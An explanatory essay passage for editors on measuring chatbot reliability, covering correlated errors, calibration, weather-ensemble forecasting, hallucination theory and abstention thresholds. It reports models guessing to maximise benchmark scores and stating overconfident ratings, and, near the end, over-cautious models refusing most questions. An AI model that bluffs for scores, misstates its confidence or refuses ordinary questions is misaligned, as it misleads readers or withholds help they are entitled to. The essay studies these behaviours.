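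The worst case is much worse with a single system, which misinforms all million readers on one fact in a hundred. With separate newspapers, the chance that ten or more get the same fact wrong, and so misinform at least 100,000 people at once, is less than one in ten million.

For opening hours, the difference hardly matters, because a thousand wasted trips are about a thousand times as bad as one. Other harms grow faster than the number of people affected. If a few voters in each of many towns miss the postal deadline, the results probably stand, but the same total in one town could change who wins. An editor should estimate the harm from such an event as a whole, because multiplying one reader's loss by the number of readers would understate it.

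Shared errors may also keep falling on the same people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues measured in 2022 how far systems built from shared components exclude the same individuals. If one newspaper describes someone wrongly, that person can point to the others, but this doesn't help if they all use the same model and repeat the error.

Real sources fall between these extremes. Newspapers that print the same agency report share its mistakes, as Baerns found. But according to the Miami Herald article, AI Overviews can give one accurate answer and one inaccurate one to the same query, seconds apart. Random sampling can cause such differences, which make it less likely that everyone gets the same wrong answer. However, one correction can fix a shared error for everyone who asks later.

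Readers who check one chatbot against another may not gain much. If two sources are each wrong on 5 per cent of answers and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one answer in 400. If they make all the same errors, both are wrong on one in 20, so the second source is useless as a check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly.

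Those correlations arise partly because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything from the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. An editor can avoid this difficulty by counting how often a second source gives the same wrong answer as the first to her readers' questions.

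Agreement between AI systems can mislead even people who know the subject. In the quiz contests studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one because of AI only 1.7 per cent of the time, but this rose to more than 10 per cent when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### How much testing a threshold needs

After setting a threshold, an editor has to show that the system meets it. Suppose she tests n answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For small p, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

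| Tolerable error rate | Answers to test, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 12 per cent (library, counting time saved) | 24 |
| 4 per cent (library, errors only) | 74 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 300 (child's medicine) | 898 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A test of 1,000 answers with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 errors in a million answers.

One error doesn't have to end the test if the editor planned for it. To show that the error rate is below one in 300, she needs about 1,420 answers if she allows one error and about 1,890 if she allows two. A larger test that allows for errors is also less likely to fail a good system. A system that errs on average once in 600 answers has half the error rate set by the medicine threshold, but only a 22 per cent chance of giving 898 answers without a mistake.

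The rule works only if the test answers are a random sample of those that readers will receive. Asking one question 898 times doesn't measure the error rate on other questions. The editor also can't keep testing until something passes, because if five systems all have error rates exactly at the limit, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If a developer fixes the errors found in one test, the next test needs new questions.

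Checking the answers can be harder than collecting them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used an AI checker to compare claims in AI Overviews with the pages they cited, and estimated from human review that its verdicts were 95.6 per cent accurate. That is accurate enough to study a system that often fails, but the checker would make far more mistakes than a system that errs once in 300 answers. The reviewers agreed with all 20 of the "incorrect" verdicts they examined, but by the same arithmetic, this shows only that fewer than about 14 per cent of such verdicts are wrong. For the medicine threshold, people would have to check the answers. At five minutes each, 898 answers would take one pharmacist about 75 hours.

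## Testing whether stated confidence matches the facts

An error rate describes a batch of answers, but a resident asking about the postal vote gets only one. A hedge such as "80 per cent likely" helps her only if the source is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the statements it makes with that confidence are true. Weather forecasters have checked their own statements this way for more than 75 years. They now also publish forecasts that a computer generates partly at random, so their work shows what a random generator needs before it can inform the public.

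### Ten forecasts scored by hand

Suppose Ana forecasts the chance of rain on each of ten days, giving 20 per cent for five of them and 80 per cent for the other five. A reliability table groups her forecasts by stated chance and compares that chance with how often it rained on those days.

| Ana's stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 | 1 | 20 per cent |
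| 80 per cent | 5 | 4 | 80 per cent |

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Brier (1950) proposed a way to score each forecast in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the modern version, rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. We subtract that outcome from the stated chance, square the difference and average the squares. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0. Ana was off by 0.2 on eight days and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16.

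Ben forecasts 50 per cent every day. It rained on half the days, so he is calibrated too, but he can't tell anyone which day to carry an umbrella. He has given only the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, and he scores 0.25.

Cora sorts the days exactly as Ana does, but says 0 instead of 20 per cent and 100 instead of 80. Eight of her ten forecasts are right if read as plain yes or no, so she is accurate. But she is overconfident, because she claimed certainty every time. Each of her two misses adds a full penalty point, so her average score over the ten days is 0.20.

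The Brier score splits into parts that show what each forecaster did wrong. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated chance of rain and the observed share. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of rain and the overall share, so it measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. In this example, the score is 0.25 plus the calibration error minus the resolution.

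| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cora | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. Anyone with Cora's record could read her 0 per cent as 20 and her 100 as 80, which turns her forecasts into Ana's, but no relabelling would improve the resolution of Ben's.

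In Brier's own example, ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times scored 0.095 in the modern form, compared with 0.21 for saying 30 per cent every time. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to bluff, and wrote that a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself". If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.16, while one who says 100 per cent can expect 0.20.

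Ten forecasts are far too few to test calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on each of five days, exactly one of those days will be wet only 41 per cent of the time. Even with 100 answers given at 90 per cent confidence, a perfectly calibrated system could easily get anywhere from 84 to 96 per cent right.

AI researchers often report a single figure, the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a system can get a perfect score of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Ben did. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds that the figure depends on how many groups researchers use. An editor should therefore also ask a supplier for the reliability table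 and the Brier score.

### Drawing fifty futures

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the measurements grow into large errors in the forecast. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Until recently, all the main ensembles calculated each forecast from the physics of the atmosphere. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble in which a machine-learning model generates each forecast, much as image generators produce pictures.

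Google DeepMind's weather model, GenCast, starts from the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier. It fills a grid of the globe with random noise, then refines the noise in stages until it becomes a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. It then uses that state to produce the next one. Thirty rounds make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with new noise produces a different forecast. A language model generates text in a similar loop, where each word it samples depends on the words it has already sampled.

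Price and colleagues used GenCast to generate 50 possible weather futures at a time for 2019 and compared them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the best in operation. GenCast did better on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, though many of these overlap. The main results leave out rain because the team didn't trust the rainfall data. GenCast was also well calibrated, and the spread among its futures roughly matched the size of its forecast errors. Its possible tracks for Typhoon Hagibis covered a wide area seven days before the storm reached Japan and had narrowed to a small one by the day before.

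The team also tested what the random draw contributes. They built a version of GenCast without it, which always produced the same next state from the same weather, and made an ensemble by varying only the starting conditions. Its forecasts were too similar, so it was consistently overconfident, and GenCast beat it on 99 per cent of the targets.

A system of this general kind is now in daily use. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, operationally alongside its physics-based ensemble, with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded AIFS ENS to a second version in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Each forecast gets its own random seed, which determines the noise that the software injects into the network (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

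Training adjusts how much that noise affects the network's forecasts. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a training score that in effect applies Brier's method to every threshold at once, scoring the chance of more than 1 millimetre of rain, of more than 2, and so on. The software generates a few forecasts, scores them together against the weather that followed, and adjusts the network. The score penalizes forecasts that agree closely but turn out wrong, as well as forecasts that vary widely when the weather was predictable.

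### From the spread to a chance of rain

Forecasters get a probability by counting how many forecasts in a set predict an event. If 17 of 50 predict at least 2 millimetres of rain in a 12-hour period, the chance of that much rain is 34 per cent. If none does, ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* suggests a chance of 1 or 2 per cent instead of zero, because fifty forecasts can easily miss a rare event. The raw shares also tend to differ from the observed frequencies, so the Met Office corrects its probabilities using past performance, as its *Understanding ensemble forecasting* explains. The same correction would turn Cora's forecasts into Ana's.

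Forecasters then check the results against weather stations and balloons. In a year of tests ending in February 2025, AIFS ENS predicted temperatures near the ground better than the physics-based ensemble did. It also predicted rainfall better for the first half of the 15-day forecast, but wind speed worse. Lang and Magnusson also list its faults. For some measurements high in the atmosphere, its forecasts spread too widely, making it underconfident. It produced traces of rain over deserts that had none. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres on the southern Alps in a day, AIFS ENS underestimated the peak by more than the physics-based ensemble did. ECMWF reports that the second version reduces the false traces of rain.

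The public never receives one of the fifty futures as a fact. If a weather service picked one at random and announced "it will rain on Saturday", it would be doing roughly what a chatbot does when it samples a date and prints it without qualification. Given the 34 per cent figure, a farmer and a wedding planner can make different decisions from the same forecast. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* reports research suggesting that people can understand and use such numbers, though forecasters used to worry that they would be confusing.

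Weather forecasts can also be checked quickly. Each day's forecast can be compared with that day's weather, which gives 365 tests a year for a single town. Part of the record is public. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* directs users to current public charts of how well its longer-range forecasts separate events from non-events. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen event had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the guide's example, forecasts of unusually cold spells in Europe scored 0.859 for the week beginning on day 5 and 0.593 for the period from day 19 to day 32. Users can see from these scores how far ahead the forecasts stop being much help.

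It is reasonable to rely on a randomly generated forecast if it has a stated probability, quick feedback and a public record. A chatbot can easily state a probability, but a resident who misses the postal-vote deadline because of a wrong answer may never tell the publisher. To get feedback, an editor would have to check a sample of answers with councils and then publish the results.

### What a language model's probabilities measure

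Language models also learn from a score that rewards accurate probabilities. But developers compare a weather model's output with the weather, while in the first stage of training they compare a language model's output with the next token in a text. A language model trained this way can be well calibrated about text without being calibrated about the world.

A model can be calibrated about the next word and still write nonsense or falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with older models that predicted each word from only the two before it. Those models were naturally calibrated about the next word but mostly wrote gibberish. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday, the sentence is almost certainly false, however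 natural each word is.

Several numbers could therefore be taken as a chatbot's confidence in the postal-vote deadline. The table adapts distinctions from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026).

| Probability | In the postal-vote example |
|---|---|
| Next token | The chance that the next token is "3" |
| Whole phrase | The chance of the exact words "3 May" |
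| Meaning | The combined chance of every wording that gives that day |
| Printed number | "90 per cent", written as part of the answer |

Only the combined chance for a meaning could be the probability that the claim is true. The printed number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not match any of the others. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that the tokens of an answer can be highly probable because they follow from mistaken reasoning. If a chatbot has just written that applications close 14 days before the election, the date it then calculates may have a probability near 1, even if the real limit is 12 days.

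Researchers can estimate the combined chance by running a chatbot many times, as forecasters do with a weather ensemble. The method in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) is to sample many answers to one question, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 45 of 50 answers give 3 May in some wording, the confidence is 90 per cent. The method needs random sampling because greedy decoding would normally produce the same answer fifty times. The paper's theory predicts that this confidence will be calibrated in models that have had only the first stage of training, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide.

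Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that methods based on agreement can miss errors that a model makes consistently, such as always giving last year's deadline.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's proof ties a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text, so it is more useful to an editor than the theorem that every model must err somewhere. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as private people's birthdays, in a model that fits its training text well, even when that text contains no errors.

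The argument starts with an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a large sample of text appear exactly once. If we removed any one of those, the remaining text would not contain it. The next birthday statement we came across would therefore have about a 20 per cent chance of being new.

If a model matches the frequencies in the text, about 20 per cent of the birthdays it generates must be ones that do not appear in that text. The model has no information about these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

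Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They used the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and considered how it would perform on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate when generating text must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this mix. If the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of the mix, the model is wrong on at least about 20 per cent of what it generates.

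The exact limit is lower than the share of facts seen once, because the proof subtracts terms that shrink as the training data grow. For birthdays in a fixed format, a share of 20 per cent means an error rate of at least 7.7 per cent with a million training examples, and at least 18.9 per cent with a billion. These figures assume perfect calibration and hold with 99 per cent probability. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20 per cent, so with enough data the share is a nearly exact estimate of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

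The result gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since software could compare the answer with the document and remove the mistake. The proof therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that restates the council's notice.

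The proof covers only base models, which have had just the first stage of training. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never errs because it answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its output no longer matches the frequencies in ordinary text, so it isn't calibrated in the sense the proof uses. But the confidence it states can still match how often it is right, which is the kind of calibration that matters to an editor. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that gives true answers and states its confidence accurately.

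In practice, though, later training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards preferred answers, but matched it less closely afterwards.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reported tests in which models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated nearly all its answers 90 or more. On straightforward questions, 123 answers in that range averaged a rating of 98.5, but only 83 per cent were right. About 21 were wrong, while the ratings implied about two. The results were much the same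 when the evidence was buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the straightforward questions and slightly overconfident on those with buried evidence.

An editor could correct GPT-5.6-sol's ratings by replacing "98 per cent" with "83 per cent". That would fix the calibration on questions like these, but almost every answer would still have the same number beside it, so she couldn't tell which ones to check. Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale, so its ratings give readers more information.

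On harder problems, stated confidence can still help sort good answers from bad. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. After removing 13 in an audit, they asked it to attempt the other 87. Its ratings scored 0.714 on the scale that ECMWF uses for its public charts, so a problem it went on to solve had usually received a higher rating than one it didn't. The score measures only the ranking, so a model could get the same score even if every rating were 30 points too high.

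A correction that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Terven and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, and used the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" to measure its confidence. They also trained a separate copy of the model to check the answers. They adjusted the confidence scores using 500 trivia questions, then applied the same adjustment to a different set of questions, keeping only answers that scored above 65 or 85 per cent. Even with the trained checker, the answers they kept were correct too rarely overall to justify those thresholds. Strict automatic marking may explain some of the shortfall, because it can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

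An editor should therefore build the reliability table from her own readers' questions, and rebuild it when the model changes. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance. Suppose a chatbot states 1,000 postal-vote deadlines with 90 per cent confidence and gets 900 right. If 50 of the answers were for towns that had just moved their deadline, the chatbot could have got only 5 of those right and 895 of the other 950. The table would show perfect calibration, even though only 10 per cent of the answers for towns with new deadlines were correct.

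## Deciding when the system should not answer

An editor who trusts a chatbot's confidence figures can use them to decide which questions the chatbot should not answer. Abstaining reduces errors even though the model has no more information than before. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But in the broadcasters' 2025 test, chatbots declined only about 0.5 per cent of questions, and a fifth of their answers had a significant accuracy problem.

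### When silence beats an answer

Suppose that a right answer does a reader some amount of good, b, and a wrong one does some amount of harm, h. Silence leaves her where she was, which counts as zero. If the chatbot has a probability p of being right, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average. That is above zero when pb + ph is greater than h, so the chatbot should answer only if

p > h / (b + h)

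If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a missed postal vote is nine times as bad as a correct date is good, the chatbot should give a date only when its probability of being right is above 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern-recognition machines that can reject an unclear input instead of classifying it.

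Unlike an average error rate, the rule can be applied to individual questions. In an invented example, a chatbot is asked 1,000 questions. It has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of 800 right and a 60 per cent chance for each of the other 200. If it answers everything, it makes 96 mistakes on average. If it answers only when its chance of being right is above 90 per cent, it makes 16, and its error rate falls from 9.6 to 2 per cent, but readers lose 120 right answers. When an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, avoiding the other 80 errors is worth 720 right answers, far more than the 120 lost. Withholding answers might not be worthwhile for questions about library opening hours, where an error does less harm.

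### Tests that reward guessing

Most public tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In such a test h is zero, so under the rule a model should always answer. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains hallucinations.

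"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One says when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and the other guesses. The guesser scores higher on nearly all of the tests the paper reviews, so a developer who picks models by score will pick the guesser. The paper proves in a few lines that guessing maximises the score. It also claims that models keep guessing because developers pursue high scores, which is a plausible account of how companies work, but the paper doesn't measure it.

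As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With b equal to 1 and h equal to t/(1 − t), the rule above reduces to answering only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

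They want the target included in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the tests that reward guessing. They also want it stated openly. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under some graders and one that guesses more does best under others, but if the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do well under all of them. Ideally the penalty would match a mistake's real-life harm, but they consider that impractical for general tests, since the harm depends on the task and the user. An editor knows her task and roughly who her readers are, so she can choose t from her own estimates of b and h.

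### What models do when they know the rule

Kalai and his co-authors tested their scoring in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by giving four leading models 4,326 short factual questions under a stated target. All four abstained more as t rose. The table gives their average scores per question, as Moon reports them. A program that always said "I don't know" would have scored 0.

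| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the higher target, Gemini 3 Pro lost an average of 1.5 points per question. A model that answered every question and got 75 per cent right would have the same score (0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5), so if Gemini skipped any questions, it was right on less than 75 per cent of those it answered. By the same arithmetic, none of the four models was right on more than 80 per cent of the answers it gave, although the models were instructed to answer only when they were more than 90 per cent confident.

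An editor can't tell from a negative score alone whether a model ignored the target or applied it faithfully to a confidence that was too high. The newer GPT-5.6-sol could fail in the second way. It was right on only 83 per cent of the straightforward questions where it rated its answer 90 or more. If it had answered exactly those questions at t = 0.9, it would have followed the rule and still lost about 0.7 points per answer. The four models in the table date from 2025, so an editor should run the same test on the version she means to use.

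#### Changing the wording and changing the target

Moon's experiments separate the possible causes, though on much smaller models. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Under the plain wording of the rule at t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

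Other changes of wording also had large effects. Asking for a reply of a few words, with the target still at 0.75, cut abstention to 9 per cent. Replacing the target with an invitation to say "I don't know" brought it to 55 per cent.

Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9 if its confidence stays the same. The three versions of OLMo 3 made inconsistent choices on 30 to 40 per cent of questions, compared with below 9 per cent for the other models.

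The models may have failed because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, so Moon gave them the probability. Each model saw its own answer with a note such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 60%", and had to give the answer or abstain. With that note, a model should answer at t = 0.5 but abstain at t = 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Some of the models seem to have weighed their own opinion of the answer against the stated figure, so this test doesn't fully isolate the fault. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers unaided, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points.

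If a supplier shows an editor a model that declines nine questions in ten, she still can't tell whether it declined the right ones or reacted to a phrase in its instructions. She can find out by asking the same questions at several targets.

#### Rewarding silence

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a different scale that rewarded abstaining. They told GPT-5 mini that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 point for a wrong one, and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". On this scale, answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence, p, is above 70 per cent, because p − (1 − p) is then greater than 0.4. About 42 per cent of its answers were wrong.

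They then raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100. Under the rule, a model should now have answered only when it was more than 99 per cent confident, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42 per cent. When they instead raised the reward for silence from 0.4 to 40, that share fell to about 29 per cent. No answer could earn more than 1 point, so a model that followed the payoffs would never have answered, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it could get right.

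Mentioning a reward for abstaining affected this model more than mentioning a penalty did. In Moon's experiments, where t was itself the reward for abstaining, raising it had almost no effect. To reconcile these results, Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is. Either way, an editor can't rely on a number in the instructions to set the model's level of caution. Some models are also too cautious. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, told to answer if at least 10 per cent confident, declined 47 per cent of the questions.

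### Putting the threshold outside the model

An operator can have software, rather than the model, decide whether to show an answer. The software gets a confidence figure by asking the model whether its own answer is true, as Terven and colleagues did. It then corrects that figure using questions that people have already marked, and shows the answer only if the result is above a threshold t. Because the software makes this comparison by ordinary arithmetic, raising t can't increase the share of questions answered.

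When Moon corrected the figures on questions from the same collection as the test, the filter behaved much as it should.

| Target | Questions answered (per cent) | Answers right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 | 71 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 89 |

With the one-line instruction to abstain, the models answered 7 to 9 per cent of questions whatever the target, so the filter gave readers many more answers at the 0.5 target. At the two higher targets, the filter did little better than never answering, because these small models rarely knew enough to meet a strict standard.

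A filter tuned on one set of questions can fail on another. Moon corrected the confidence figures on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and then applied the filter to PopQA, which includes many facts about little-known subjects. At t = 0.75, the filter answered 29 per cent of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. When Moon swapped the two sets, the filter was too cautious but did no damage. An editor who can't tune a filter on her readers' own questions should therefore tune it on harder ones.

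Terven and colleagues trained a separate checker that improved on this kind of filter. On TriviaQA, the system with the simple filter answered 20.2 per cent of questions and got 23 per cent of those wrong. With the trained checker, it answered 30.9 per cent and got 14.5 per cent of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 45 mistakes in both cases, but 264 right answers instead of 156. On a second set of questions, the checker did better than the simple filter but still worse than never answering.

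Both teams also tried training the model to decide when to answer. Terven and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers and penalised it for wrong ones, using only 504 questions, and none of their variations produced a consistent gain. Moon trained OLMo 3 on two targets, 0.5 and 0.9. At an easier target of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered fewer questions than at 0.5. Training on four targets corrected this, but when Moon added the request to keep replies short, that version went back to answering 93 per cent of questions at t = 0.75. The method showed some promise with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to score better than it would by never answering, at a target it hadn't trained on.

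An outside filter requires a second query for every answer, and someone has to mark questions for it. The set of marked questions does not have to be huge. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon's filter did worse than never answering when it had 100 marked questions, but better when it had 200.

### How the Associated Press decides to wait

News organisations face the same decision on election nights. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that counts votes and declares winners, says it calls a race only once it has determined that the trailing candidates can't catch up. It doesn't publish projections or name likely winners. In a lopsided state it may declare a winner as soon as the polls close, relying on a survey of voters and past results. In a close one it may wait for days, and it generally doesn't call the race if a recount could change the outcome.

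AP says it was right in 99.9 per cent of the races it called in 2020, including every state's presidential and congressional races. Others can easily check such a record against official results.

On election night in 2000, the American television networks let the standard slip and had to withdraw two calls in the same state. Shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time, they declared that Al Gore had won Florida, the state that would decide the presidency. They withdrew that call about two hours later. Soon after 2 a.m. they declared that George W. Bush had won Florida and the presidency, and Gore phoned Bush to concede. By about 4 a.m. they had withdrawn that call too, and Gore had taken back his concession. Bush's final margin in Florida was 537 votes.

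The networks got their figures from the same consortium, so they made the same mistakes within minutes of each other. AP, another member of the consortium, joined in the first wrong call but not the second. It also kept its own count, in which Bush's lead was shrinking.

A correct call can still be premature. AP declared Joe Biden the winner in Arizona in the early hours of 4 November 2020, while several networks waited until 12 November. Biden won the state by 10,457 votes, about 0.3 percentage points. Some analysts thought AP had called it too soon, and the result doesn't prove them wrong, because whether the call was premature depends on how strong the evidence was that night. An editor should likewise judge a chatbot's decisions to answer by the strength of the evidence at the time, over many questions, rather than by whether one risky answer happened to be right.

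AP can keep a strict standard because its silence is temporary and only partial. More votes arrive until the answer is clear, and anyone can read the count in the meantime. If a chatbot says it doesn't know the postal-vote deadline, no further evidence arrives unless somebody fetches it. A chatbot would come closest to AP's practice by searching again before giving up, and then telling the resident what it did find.

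### What silence costs

A cautious chatbot withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Zong and colleagues measured how many right answers were withheld by asking the model for its best guess after each refusal. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA under three sets of instructions, calculated per 1,000 questions from their reported rates. The fuller prompt asks for a confidence figure, states the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The last two columns use the scoring of Kalai and colleagues, in which never answering scores 0.

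| Instructions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about abstaining | 453 | 517 | 3 | −64 | −1,098 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 226 | 64 | 257 | 162 | 34 |
| The fuller prompt | 364 | 200 | 86 | 164 | −236 |

Under the simple instruction, the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Zong and colleagues consider this excessive and prefer their fuller prompt, which gave readers 138 more right answers but also 136 more wrong ones. The two prompts are about equally good if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. When a wrong answer does more harm than that, as with a voting deadline, the simple instruction is better on these figures. Under the payoffs stated in the fuller prompt, the model earned about 338 points, and it would have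 earned 400 by never answering.

But the choice of instruction depends on the model. The same simple instruction made a small Llama model refuse 99.8 per cent of questions, too many for any editor to use it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent. An editor therefore has to test each instruction on the model she uses.

#### Where the reader goes next

So far silence has counted as zero, as if a reader who got no answer simply stopped. Usually she looks somewhere else. Suppose she would find the right answer there with probability q, at a cost k in time or trouble, and that a mistake from either source would do the same harm. Sending her away is then worth q(b + h) − h − k, and answering is worth p(b + h) − h. The chatbot should answer if

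p > q − k / (b + h)

In the library example, people's usual sources were right 96 per cent of the time, and looking up the hours took two minutes longer than asking the chatbot. A wrong answer wasted 24 minutes on average (half an hour in four cases out of five). The chatbot should answer if its confidence is above 0.96 − 2/24, or about 88 per cent. This matches the 12 per cent error rate that the library could tolerate once the time saved was taken into account. But the chatbot now applies the limit to each question, so it can decline the doubtful ones even when its average accuracy is good enough.

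A parent with the medicine leaflet to hand has a better than 99 per cent chance (q) of getting the dose right and loses almost nothing by reading it, so a chatbot that is only 95 per cent sure of the dose should send her to the leaflet. Refusing is more dangerous when the parent has no leaflet and may guess instead. Zong and colleagues give a similar case from law. Someone with no legal training who has just filed a claim in the same court as a friend might reasonably tell the friend the deadline, if the date is close and the friend can't afford a lawyer.

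Since a chatbot rarely knows which parent it is talking to, what it says when it refuses matters a great deal. "I can't help with that" changes neither q nor k. A refusal that gives a pharmacist's number or links to the council's notice makes the reader more likely to find the right answer and makes it easier to find. By the formula, this also justifies a higher threshold, because a refusal now does the reader less harm. An editor who wants a cautious system should therefore put work into its referrals.

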